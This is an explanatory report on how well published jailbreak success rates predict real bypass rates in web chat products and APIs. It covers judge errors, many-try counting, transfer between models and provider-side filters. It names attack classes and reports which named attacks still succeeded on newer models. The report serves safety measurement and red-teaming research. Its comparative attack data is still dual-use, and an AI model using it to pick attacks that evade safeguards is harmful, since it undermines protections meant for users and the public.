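# How well published jailbreak success rates predict bypass rates in web chat products and through APIs

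## What is a simulated refusal profile, and what is it meant to predict?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their models to answer most requests but refuse some, such as requests for malware or help building weapons. Older models often refused with a stock phrase. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, examined 144 unexplained refusals from OpenAI's GPT-4o and found that 72% were identical, on the pattern "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Newer models vary the wording more and tend to give reasons.

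A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce content that its developer has told it to refuse. One class of jailbreak wraps the request in a story or role-play, another translates it into a language that was rare in the model's training data, and another builds up to it over several turns of conversation.

Requests reach a model by different routes, or access surfaces. Software developers usually use an API (application programming interface), where their program sends requests to an address, the API endpoint, and receives the model's output. Most other people use a web product, a chat service in a browser, such as ChatGPT. Besides the model, a web product includes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the provider places before the user's message. It also has tools, account rules and safety filters, which are classifiers outside the main model that may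 block or change inputs or outputs. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, use "model" only for what the API serves and "system" for the consumer product around it. An outsider sees only the final reply. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that a researcher whose request fails cannot easily tell whether a filter caught the input, the model declined or the interface cut the answer short.

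The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate (ASR), which in its simplest form is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, computes it this way in *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*. The judge of what counts as a success can be a person, a rule that looks for keywords, or another model.

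In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write the set-up as *R* = *L*(*P*; φ), where *P* is a harmful prompt, *L* is the target system, φ is its configuration (such as the system prompt and sampling settings) and *R* is the response. A judge *J* gives each response a 1 or a 0. For *n* requests with one attempt each, the attack success rate (ASR) is the average of the *n* verdicts. They treat this average as an estimate of the probability that the system produces content that really is disallowed when the request comes from the population of interest. Changing the system, the configuration or the population changes which probability is being estimated.

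The bypass rate is the share of disallowed requests for which the complete product, with all its safeguards, delivers usable disallowed content. A published attack success rate (ASR) can differ from the bypass rate in several ways at once. The researchers may have tested a bare model, used a judge that accepted useless answers, and counted attempts rather than requests.

### Building the table

A simulated refusal profile is a table of assumed refusal probabilities for each class of attack. The probabilities come from papers, and the table is used instead of querying a live system. The name is descriptive, and the practice does not seem to have a standard one.

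Suppose a team wants to know how often people get disallowed answers out of a chat product. It sorts the attacks it expects into classes. For each class it looks up an ASR, perhaps in a large comparative evaluation such as Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, provide; Chouldechova and colleagues count 17 jailbreak methods in that work. One minus the ASR is the refusal probability. The team then decides what share of all attempts each class will make up, multiplies, and adds. With invented figures:

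| Attack class | Share of attempts | Published ASR | Assumed refusal probability | Contribution to the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 20% | 40 points |
| B | 30% | 50% | 50% | 15 points |
| C | 20% | 20% | 80% | 4 points |
| Total | 100% | | | **59%** |

The sum is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.59, a predicted bypass rate of 59%. This assumes one attempt per request. Retries can raise the success rate per request above the rate per attempt. For example, an attack that works on 20% of attempts, tried five times on the same request, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, if the attempts are independent. The team therefore has to know whether each paper reports success per attempt or per request before putting rates from different papers in the same column.

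The shares matter as much as the rates. If class C made up half of the attempts and class A a fifth, the same published ASRs would give 41%. Jailbreak papers generally can't be used to estimate the shares, because researchers run each method on a fixed list of requests and do not record how often real users try it.

The prediction also depends on which ASR is used. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored attacks in low-resource languages at 96.0% with a keyword judge and at 2.7% with a stricter model-based one. Using the first figure in the row for class A gives a prediction of 67%, and using the second gives 20%. *Fair ASR* (2026) adds that researchers usually test each method under its own budget of attempts and auxiliary model calls, which makes rates from different papers hard to compare. This problem affects every row of a profile assembled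 from several papers.

The team can also turn the table into a mock target, a small program that randomly refuses or answers each attack in the assumed proportion. Over 1,000 attempts split as above, about 95 runs in 100 would land between 56% and 62%. That range reflects only random variation between runs. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish reliability, which concerns sampling variation, from validity, which concerns whether the number measures the right thing. Simulating more attempts improves reliability but not validity.

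Red-teaming software, which tests a system by attacking it, already includes mock targets for more modest purposes. 0DIN's *Mock LLM* is a test server bundled with a vulnerability scanner. It has three preset response modes, one of which always returns safe answers. Its listed uses include checking the installation and seeing what a report looks like when the outcomes are known. The scanner garak has a test target that returns only empty strings, and the walkthrough in garak's *Basic test* ends with a score of 10 out of 10. A refusal profile is easier than that score to mistake for evidence about a chatbot, because the profile's rates come from experiments on real models.

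Researchers who can query a model have better ways to fill in the table. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (2025) describes one in which the researchers ask the model whether it will comply with a query or refuse it, record the probability it assigns to each answer, then repeat the question with the options swapped and average the results. They warn that nobody has validated this average as the model's real refusal probability. A more direct method is to sample many replies and count the refusals. By default, garak collects ten outputs per prompt because most systems respond differently from one query to the next. Both methods produce estimates for the model being queried, whereas a profile takes its estimates from published papers and so reflects whatever model, configuration and judge each paper used, often a year or more earlier.

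### Why people use a table instead of the product

Live tests take a lot of work. To compare web products with APIs on ordinary benchmark questions, Wang and colleagues wrote software to operate the chat pages and set up eleven accounts with three providers. They sent at most 150 queries in any three-hour window and paused for two hours whenever they hit a rate limit. To make repeated runs feasible, they cut the 28,659 questions in six of their nine benchmarks to 858. Collection still lasted from 6 March to 24 May 2026.

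Unit 42 had access only through web interfaces, so it found automated attack tools impractical and tested 17 products by hand. Its design called for 25 attempts with each of eight attack strategies on every product, or 3,400 attempts for a single type of disallowed content, and it covered eight types of goal. At the pace Wang and colleagues limited themselves to, 3,400 queries would take 68 hours of continuous running, not counting the time needed to judge the answers.

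Contracts are the other obstacle. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT for individuals, prohibit users from extracting output automatically or programmatically and from bypassing safety mitigations. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also prohibit bypassing protective measures, and they allow automated access only through an API key or where the company explicitly permits it. Separate business terms apply to both companies' APIs, so a researcher who moves to the API avoids the ban on automation. But OpenAI's services agreement, in a copy from June 2025, also prohibits bypassing safeguards, which on a plain reading is what a jailbreak test attempts to do.

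It is unclear how often companies enforce such clauses against researchers. Longpre and colleagues reported in March 2024 that some researchers feared suspension or legal action, that companies had already suspended accounts during good-faith research, and that this pushed people towards milder topics. They asked developers to promise legal and technical protection for good-faith research.

By comparison, a simulated refusal profile requires only some reading and a spreadsheet. It needs no account and no disallowed requests, and researchers can recalculate it in seconds when they change the assumed mix of attacks. That may be enough for planning, such as deciding how many test cases a later live study needs, but quoting the 59% as a finding about a product would be misleading.

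### Level, ranking and direction

People ask at least three different things of a profile, and it can be wrong about one while right about another.

The most demanding prediction is the level of the bypass rate, here that the product complies with 59% of disallowed requests. That figure is correct only if the shares and all the rates are right and the rates carry over from the tested set-up to the product, or if the errors happen to cancel. Estimating how many harmful answers a service gives in a month requires this level.

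Predicting the ranking of attacks requires less accuracy than predicting the bypass rate. Suppose the true rates on the product are all half the published ones. The bypass rate drops to 29.5%, but class A remains the most effective attack and class C the least. Errors that differ in proportion between classes can change the order. If the provider has trained its model against class A in particular, so that class A now works on 10% of attempts while the rates for B and C stay the same, the bypass rate is 24% and the attack with the best published record is the least effective of the three. The order can also change when the target stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attack methods just by changing the number and arrangement of attempts.

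Ranking products is harder than ranking attacks. A table with one rate per attack class gives the same 59% for every product, so it cannot rank them. The team needs separate rates for each underlying model and has to assume that the products rank in the same order as their models. Wang and colleagues give some reason to doubt this assumption. They found that accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the web product, but the rank correlation between the two orderings of seven systems averaged only 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. They measured general ability, bias and sycophancy, not jailbreaks, so their figures do not transfer to bypass rates. Estimates of bypass rates could still have the same problem, because small errors in the rates can come with large errors in the ranking, particularly when the systems' scores are close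 together.

The last kind of prediction is the direction of change over time. A single profile can't show this, so a forecast requires either two tables from different dates or an added assumption, typically that attacks become less effective once they are public. Unit 42 offers some support for that assumption. "Do anything now", a well-known older attack that asks the model to play an unrestricted persona, succeeded in only 7.5% to 9.2% of attempts across the 17 products it tested, in data up to November 2024. The team thought better safety training was the likely reason. However, it measured the products only once, so the evidence for a decline depends on comparison with others' earlier reports.

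Even a correct forecast of how often old attacks succeed may be of little use for predicting a product's overall bypass rate. The rates in a profile are usually for static attacks, which are fixed in advance. People who use adaptive attacks revise them in response to the defences they meet, so new methods can raise the overall bypass rate even while every attack listed in an old profile succeeds less often.

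No published study appears to have built a profile from papers, run the same mix of attacks on a live chat product and compared the predicted and observed bypass rates. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) comes closest. It infers a model's ASR from a sample of other models with known scores, but does not predict the bypass rate of a product with its filters and account rules. Wang and colleagues compared web products with APIs without trying any jailbreaks, and Unit 42 tried jailbreaks on web products but had no API results for comparison. The common view that profiles overestimate the bypass rate is therefore inferred from separate findings about lenient judges, safeguards that many papers left out and old attacks that have stopped working. That inference is reasonable for most large products, but nobody has measured the size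 of the error.

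## Why do jailbreak papers report high success rates?

Repeating a jailbreak experiment usually gives a success rate close to the published one. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to turn jailbreak papers into working programs, and reproduced 30 attacks. The rates in the original papers average 84%. With the same requests and target model, and the same judge where feasible, the reproduced rates were 0.26 percentage points higher on average. Individual rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 points, ranging from 16 points below to 20 above. The agents got an extra repair attempt only when a reproduction fell more than 10 points short, and without those repairs the average reproduced rate would have been roughly two points lower.

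Jailbreak papers report high success rates mainly because of how their experiments are set up. A team building a refusal profile can usually trust that an attack achieved its reported rate in that set-up.

Small details of a test's set-up can change the measured success rate. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one attack on one small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The attack's ASR ranged from 71% to 85% depending on choices such as the chat format version and the numerical precision of the model's weights, and it fell to 47% when they left out the system message. Test sets are also small, with some papers using only 40 or 50 requests. Even with 150 requests, of which 75 succeed, Beyer and colleagues calculate a 95% interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. But this kind of noise can lower a rate as easily as raise it, so it can't explain why published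 rates are so high.

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for comparing attack success rates (ASRs). The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing. They liken violating it to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate measures its quantity accurately. To make both conditions checkable, they want researchers to write down what counts as success, which population of requests they care about, and the attack setting, including the attacker's access and resources. The same conditions apply to a refusal profile, because it compares a paper's ASR with a product's bypass rate. That comparison fails the first condition if the paper counts a success when any one of many tries works, and the second if the paper's judge is lenient.

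### Judges that accept failures

Let α be the true success rate. A judge recognises some share of real successes (its true positive rate, TPR) and wrongly accepts some share of failures (its false positive rate, FPR). For one attempt per request, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected ASR as

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Take a true rate of 10% and a judge that catches 95% of successes but passes 20% of failures. The expected ASR is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.275, or 27.5%. Nearly two thirds of those "successes" are failures. The error depends heavily on the true rate:

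| True success rate | ASR reported by this judge |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 10% | 27.5% |
| 50% | 57.5% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 100% | 95% |

This judge overstates every true success rate below 80%. It scores an attack that never works at 20%, so the overstatement is largest for well-defended systems, where attacks fail most often.

Anyone who knows the judge's two error rates can calculate the true success rate, α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), which here gives (0.275 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 10%. In practice the error rates vary with the target and the attack, and papers rarely report them separately. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the expected ASRs are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems. They also cite a real example in which a rule-based judge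 and a judge using GPT-4 both often mistook a safe behaviour of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) compared existing methods for judging jailbreaks with human ratings and found that the methods significantly overstated how well jailbreaks worked. It also found that jailbreaks which get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable. A judge that only checks for a refusal therefore counts many vague or wrong answers as successes. The paper's own judge scores how useful the answer is to someone who wanted the disallowed content.

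Keyword judges are still used, and Nguyen and colleagues show how one can go wrong. Their keyword judge counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. It gave low-resource-language attacks the 96.0% success rate mentioned earlier, while a judge model following the StrongREJECT instructions gave them 2.7%. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses from one of the three target models and found that 31 just translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

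Across all eight attacks and three models in that study, the average success rate was 68.3% with the keyword judge, 26.8% with the StrongREJECT-style judge, and 20.0% with a trained classifier. The last two differed much more on DeepInception, an attack that hides the request in nested fiction, which scored 0% with the classifier and 37.3% with the StrongREJECT-style judge. Without human labels for each response, nobody can tell which of the two was more accurate. A large part of the keyword figure came from how the researchers scored the answers.

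A judge model can also give the same response different verdicts if its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is above zero. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of the chip company Qualcomm, compared the usual rule, which counts one harmful verdict as a success, with a rule that requires ten harmful verdicts out of ten. The stricter rule lowered ASR by 12 to 24 points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. The drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was zero, so the judge's randomness caused all of it.

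The lower figures may be too low, because requiring unanimous verdicts also throws out real successes. A judge that correctly flags a harmful response 95% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time. Under the ten-verdict rule, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the ASR of one multi-turn attack from 86% to 32%, a drop that probably reflects the judge more than the attack. The exact figures are also somewhat uncertain, because the paper gives its test set as 10 prompts in one place and 1,000 in another. The attacks ranked the same under both rules, though, so this kind of judge noise may distort a profile's ranking less than its level.

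According to Monteuuis and colleagues, a 2026 study by Schwinn and colleagues found that judge models were on average only slightly better than a coin flip at assessing responses to adversarial attacks.

### Many tries counted as one success

Many papers count a request as a success if any one of several tries works. If each of *K* independent tries has probability *p* of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A 5% chance per try therefore becomes 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, over 50 tries. A team that uses 92% as the probability for a single message overstates it by a factor of more than 18.

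Suppose the 80% for class A in the previous section's invented profile was the share of requests where at least one of 50 tries succeeded. If every try had the same, independent chance of success, that chance would be about 3.2%. The predicted bypass rate for one attempt per request would then fall from 59% to about 21%.

That conversion is accurate only if all requests are about equally hard, and they usually aren't. If request *i* succeeds with probability *pᵢ* on each try, the expected success rate over *K* tries is the average of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)^*K* over the requests. If half of the requests succeed 10% of the time and the other half never do, the average chance per try is still 5%, but the rate over 50 tries is about 50%, not 92%. Something like this probably happened when Nguyen and colleagues tried DeepInception with five responses per request instead of one on the small model Vicuna.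 Its ASR rose from 32% to 66%, whereas the formula with equal chances gives 85%.

Chouldechova and colleagues showed the same thing more systematically by sampling 49 responses from Meta's Llama 2 to each of 100 requests under each of 49 generation settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. The rate for at least one success in 49 rose steadily with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. A many-try rate can therefore go up while the average chance per message stays the same. Converting one into the other requires the results for each request, which papers often leave out.

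Some papers compare one method's success rate over many tries with another's on a single try. One reported 89% for Generation Exploitation, which resamples the model under many settings, and 31% for GCG, an established attack. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that Generation Exploitation had 392 tries at each request, while GCG had one. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

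They then tested how much of a sophisticated attack's score comes from retrying alone. They sent plain requests, with no jailbreak, to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and sampled 50 responses to each at a very high temperature. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In the comparison by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on that model with about the same number of tries. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap doesn't show that the best method works better than retrying. Still, most of the other methods scored below 60%, less than the 83% from retrying plain requests.

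Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test on the same model at an ordinary temperature. With one response per request, none of their 50 plain requests succeeded under any judge. With 100 responses per request, the share of requests with at least one success was 100% under the keyword judge, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the StrongREJECT-style judge. One author's informal reading gave about 42%. Retrying still raised the success rate substantially under the stricter judges, and the remaining disagreement shows how false positives accumulate when a judge scores 100 responses per request.

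The two errors compound. Suppose an attack works on 2% of tries, and the judge catches 95% of successes but also marks only 5% of failures as successes. The judge then records a success on 6.8% of tries. A paper that allows 20 independent tries per request would report a success rate of 1 − 0.932²⁰, or about 76%. The true chance of at least one success is 33% over those 20 tries and 2% for a single message.

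A success rate that counts a request as bypassed if any of many tries works is the right measure of whether a determined person eventually gets an answer, since that person can also ask 50 times. It applies to a product only if the product allows as many tries as in the paper's test and those tries are about as independent.

Some of the requests in Chu and colleagues' test set were also hardly disallowed. All 160 are meant to violate providers' usage policies, yet 31% to 52% of them, depending on the model, succeeded on the first try without any jailbreak. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that broke no rule. Answers to those last two raise the ASR even though the model bypassed no restriction by giving them.

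### Old and small targets

The 84% average at the start of this section comes almost entirely from two models. For each paper, Fang and colleagues took the most recent GPT model in the main results. In 28 of the 30 papers, that was GPT-4 or GPT-4o, even though the papers run up to December 2025 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 by then.

They then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using the same requests from AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful instructions, and GPT-4o as the judge. The attacks' average success rate was 74.5% on GPT-4o, 29.5% on GPT-5.1 and 9.1% on GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. Since the requests and the judge stayed the same, the drop from 74.5% to 29.5% is the best evidence here of how much the choice of target matters. Part of the drop may be because the attacks' designers tuned them on older models, and retuning could raise the rates on GPT-5.1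 again.

The average hides an enormous spread. On GPT-5.1 individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%, and six of the 30 scored zero. The published rates gave little warning of which would do so:

| Attack | Date of paper | Published ASR and target | ASR on GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | November 2023 | 41.6%, GPT-4 | 0% |
| TAP | December 2023 | 94%, GPT-4o | 0% |
| AIR | October 2024 | 95%, GPT-4o | 78% |
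| AIM | June 2025 | 94%, GPT-4 | 0% |
| JAIL-CON-CIT | October 2025 | 92%, GPT-4o | 94% |

Some of these papers used different requests or judges from the GPT-5.1 tests, so the two columns of rates are not strictly comparable. But a refusal profile would list nearly the same published rate for each of the last four attacks, even though two of them never worked on GPT-5.1 and the other two usually did.

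Researchers often choose small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because they cost less and allow attacks that need access to the model's internals. Monteuuis and colleagues also give a legal reason. They tested only open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters because they expected systematic jailbreak tests on commercial APIs to break the providers' terms. They leave open whether their results extend to heavily safety-trained commercial models.

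Small models aren't always easy to jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues tested persuasion-based prompts on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. Under the StrongREJECT-style judge, the success rate was 100% on Vicuna, 36% on Qwen3 and 22% on Llama 2, so a paper that tested only Vicuna would have reported only the 100%.

### Selection before publication, training after it

Researchers have a reason to publish attacks that score well and drop those that don't. Souly and colleagues wrote in 2024 that jailbreak developers substantially exaggerate the effectiveness of their jailbreaks, perhaps more often than not. This is a judgement about exaggeration in the field generally, not about unpublished failures. None of the studies discussed here measures how many weak results went unpublished.

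Reporting only the best variant of an attack can inflate its success rate, even when everyone is honest. Suppose a group tests 20 variants on 50 requests and writes up the one that scores highest. If every variant has a true success rate of 50%, the highest score will average about 63% by luck alone.

If luck of this kind explained much of the published success rates, the rates should fall when somebody repeats the experiments. The near-zero average gap in *Jailbreak Foundry* suggests that they don't fall much, although the one-sided repairs and the reuse of the same test sets weaken that evidence. Repeating published experiments can't reveal the other form of selection, in which methods that failed are never published. A profile built from papers would therefore contain only attacks that worked somewhere, while users presumably also try ineffective ones.

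Publication also lets developers train later models against an attack. The original rate was correct for the model at the time, but it overstates the rate for a model trained on examples of that attack. The zero success rates for DeepInception and TAP on GPT-5.1 are consistent with this, as are reports that old attacks now do poorly on live products, discussed in a later section.

The evidence for specific training against published attacks is circumstantial, however. Age does not explain the pattern well, since AIM, from June 2025, scored 0% on GPT-5.1, whereas AIR, eight months older, scored 78%. Better general safety training could produce the same 0% scores without any examples of TAP in the training data. To separate the two explanations, a developer would have to test a model before and after training on a named attack, using both that attack and others of the same class that were left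 out of the training data. None of the studies here does this. Either explanation makes an old rate too high, so the cause matters less for a profile. It matters more for predicting how well the next attack will work, because training against one method may not help against another.

### Does an attack carry over to another model?

A profile relies on transfer, meaning that an attack that worked on the paper's target also works on the model behind the product. Transfer was often poor in the common set-up used by Fang and colleagues. The attack JAIL-CON-CIT scored 0% on GPT-OSS-120B and 100% on Qwen3-14B, and the attack EquaCode ranged from 2% to 100% across the ten models.

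Even when attacks are grouped into classes, as in a profile, success rates measured on one model can be wrong for another, both in their level and in how the classes rank. Attacks that revise their prompts using the target's replies averaged 71.5% on GPT-4, against 45.0% for attacks that draw many candidates and keep the best. On GPT-5.1 the order was reversed, with prompt-revising attacks at 26.8% and best-of-many attacks at 50.9%. Requests disguised as code or other formal structures averaged 65.2% on GPT-5.1 and 2.1% on GPT-OSS-120B.

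Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied what predicts whether a jailbreak that works on one model will work on another. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 inputs. They ran every input ten times on each of 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. The StrongREJECT judge scored each answer from 0 to 1. They defined an input's strength on a model as its mean score over the ten answers, and judged its success by the highest of the ten scores, with a threshold of 0.5.

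They measured the similarity of two models using 10,000 harmless prompts. Each model represents a prompt internally as a long list of numbers, and these lists can be compared to find the prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in that model. Similarity is the number of neighbour pairs found in both models divided by the number found in either. Because the prompts are harmless, the measure does not depend on how the models refuse.

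For each pair of models, they then measured how well an input's strength on one model (the source) predicts its success on the other (the target). They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen input that works on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen input that fails on the target. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Prediction improved as the models became more similar. No highly similar pair had poor transfer, but dissimilar pairs varied widely and some transferred well. The relationship between similarity and transfer was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

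A second experiment suggests that similarity between models is a cause of transfer. In each of three pairs of models, Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair. In all three, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model then worked better on the model it had copied, even though the training used none of that model's answers to harmful requests.

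This is useful for choosing which attacks to test on a new model, but less useful for a refusal profile. AUROC measures how well the inputs are ranked, so it can be high even when far fewer of them succeed on the target than on the source. The success label is also based on the best of ten answers, so it measures success over many tries rather than one. Computing similarity requires the target's internal representations, which outsiders cannot see for a commercial chat model. Angell and colleagues also report that weaker judges greatly overestimated transfer in their experiments because they counted harmless non-refusals as successes. Judge error therefore inflates both the published rate in a profile and the evidence that the rate carries over.

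*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* compares models' responses, so it doesn't need access to their internals. The study used responses from 82 models from 24 providers to 2,622 test prompts. A separate program turned each response into a list of numbers, which were used to place models with similar responses close together on a map. Given a few responses from a new model, the method places it on the map and estimates its overall ASR from its neighbours. It does not predict whether a particular attack will work on another model. The paper tests transfer only for defences, which worked less well the further apart two models were.

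The method predicts attack success rates fairly well. Each of 200 random splits used 50 models to fit the method and 29 others to test it. With five prompts per new model and a standard statistical model of test difficulty, the estimates were off by about 11 percentage points on average under a keyword judge. Another test measured how well the method identifies the most vulnerable quarter of models, using a score that combines the share of flagged models that are truly vulnerable with the share of vulnerable models that are flagged. The method scored 0.84 with 10 prompts and 0.94 with 50, compared with about 0.25 for random guessing.

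At 50 prompts, though, 84% of the weight in the estimate came from counting successes among those prompts, and the other 16% came from the map. The map helps most when there are very few direct tests, but the method still needs at least a few responses from the system in question, which a table drawn from papers never has. Harmless prompts placed the models about as well as a typical category of harmful ones, so a researcher might get a rough estimate without sending any disallowed requests.

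A further experiment tested Google's small Gemma 3 4B with 100 different system prompts and changed nothing else. The model's ASR ranged from 22% to 80%. Even a rate measured on the exact model a provider uses may therefore not hold under that provider's system prompt.

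## What stands between the user and the model in a web product and in an API?

A system prompt is one of several things that can make results in a chat product differ from a published success rate. Wang and colleagues divide the path from request to reply into nine layers to explain why accuracy differed between web products and APIs. The last column below, on refusals, is inference; they did not measure it.

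| Layer | Web product | API | Likely effect on the web product's bypass rate, compared with a default API call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Input handling | A text box, possibly with some preprocessing | A structured message built by the developer's program | Lower for attacks that depend on the message format |
| 2. Accounts and routing | Account, subscription tier, test groups | An API key tied to an organisation | Depends on how quickly the provider suspends accounts |
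| 3. User context | Custom instructions, memory, chat history | Whatever messages the developer sends | Either direction |
| 4. Provider's instructions | A system prompt, partly or wholly hidden | None by default | Probably lower |
| 5. Inference settings | The provider's defaults | Partly open to the developer | Lower for attacks that need unusual settings |
| 6. Serving | Scheduling, caching, rate limits | Similar, perhaps under other policies | Lower if rate limits cut down retries |
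| 7. Model version | The model picked in the interface | The closest named model | Either direction |
| 8. Tools | May run automatically | None unless the developer asks for them | Either direction |
| 9. Output processing | Formatting, citations, possible filters | The raw response | Lower if a filter runs only on the web |

Wang and colleagues matched several layers between the web products and the APIs. They sent plain text, switched off personalisation and disabled tools, except for Gemini's web search, which could not be turned off, so they asked the model not to use it. Through the API they varied the system prompt and the inference settings, but neither change reliably closed the accuracy gap. They could not observe the serving layer or confirm that both routes used the same version of the model.

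Turning off memory and search makes sense for the study's question, but those features could affect refusals, and ordinary users leave them on. A jailbreak study that copied this design would test the product without them.

The list also has no separate entry for a safety filter on incoming requests, and it includes filters only as a possible part of output processing. This hardly matters for school maths questions, but for disallowed requests the filters may matter more than any other layer. Anthropic documents its filters in some detail, and most of what follows relies on its own descriptions rather than independent tests. OpenAI and Google may arrange their products differently.

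### From the text box to the model

One person might type a disallowed request into claude.ai, Anthropic's web product, while another sends the same text through the API to a model with the same name.

Web and API requests both arrive under an account that Anthropic can restrict or ban. This does little to stop a first attempt, but it limits how many attempts a person gets. An API account often belongs to a company whose customers write the requests, so banning it also blocks customers who did nothing wrong. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, since 20 October 2026 such companies have been able to tell Anthropic which customer each request is for, and Anthropic can then act against that customer instead of the whole organisation.

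Some employers also screen the prompts their staff send through a web product. Organisations on Claude's Enterprise plan can have claude.ai hold each prompt until their own security server allows or denies it. Two people using the same web page can therefore have different bypass rates, and a researcher's tests from a personal account would not go through the employer's filter.

Anthropic then adds a system prompt to the web request. According to its *System prompts*, claude.ai and the desktop and mobile apps start every conversation with one, and updates to it do not apply to the API. For current models, Anthropic publishes only the version it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with search on use unpublished versions. Turning on search therefore changes the instructions as well as the tools, and a researcher who pastes the published prompt into an API call reproduces the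 instructions for only some chats.

It is hard to say whether this prompt lowers the bypass rate, or by how much. Anthropic says it uses the prompt to supply up-to-date information and to encourage behaviour such as discussing topics factually. System prompts can greatly raise or lower a model's ASR, as in the Gemma 3 experiment, so "probably lower" in the table is a guess about what a provider would want.

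A developer using the API has more control over what the model reads than a web user does. The developer's program supplies all the messages and can alter earlier ones, and its system prompt may be stricter or looser than the provider's. With some models, the program can also raise the temperature or write the opening words of the model's reply, which is called prefilling. Web users have no direct equivalent of these controls, so published success rates for attacks that need them are of little use for predicting bypass rates in the web product.

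Anthropic has been removing some of the controls its API gives users. Requests to Claude Haiku 5.5, launched on 7 October 2026, can fail if they set the temperature or prefill a reply. On models that restrict temperature, an attack that resamples at dozens of temperatures may no longer run through the API either. Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if a program changes an earlier message and then sends back the model's reasoning from a later turn.

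### Filters run on both surfaces

For Anthropic's recent models, safety filters stand between the user and the model in the API as well as in the web product. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 all include safety filters that can decline an API request. Anthropic says the biology filters on Fable 5 check both the user's request and the model's output. Filters that can cut off an API answer partway through are older and start with the Claude 4 models, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*.

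When a filter blocks a call to Anthropic's API, the call returns a normal response marked as a refusal, usually with a category. The named categories are cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and a general one for other parts of the usage policy. Anthropic also marks a response as a refusal when the model itself declines, but it uses the category to show which filter blocked a request. This partly solves the problem that Longpre and colleagues raised about telling a filter's block from a refusal by the model.

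On the web, the filters may have more to check. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, web search results, files and content from connected services. A request that passes in an API call with no other context could be blocked on the web because of something in an uploaded file. This would lower the bypass rate but also block more harmless requests. Memory and files could also help an attacker by putting a disallowed request in an innocent-looking context. No measurement here shows which effect is larger.

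The filters also vary by subject. Anthropic sets safeguards separately for each model and policy category. Those on Fable 5 and 5.1 aim to block offensive cybersecurity techniques and a large fraction of dual-use biology, work such as virology and drug design that has both harmful and legitimate uses. Anthropic calls these blocks intentionally broad and does not recommend either model for professional biology research.

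A request for attack software and a request for a fraudulent letter may therefore face quite different defences, even when both use the same jailbreak. A refusal profile with one rate per attack class averages over that difference. If those rates come from papers that tested mostly general harmful requests, the profile could greatly overstate the bypass rate for biology and be more accurate for fraud. Splitting each row by subject would help, although few papers report enough requests per subject to give a rate for each.

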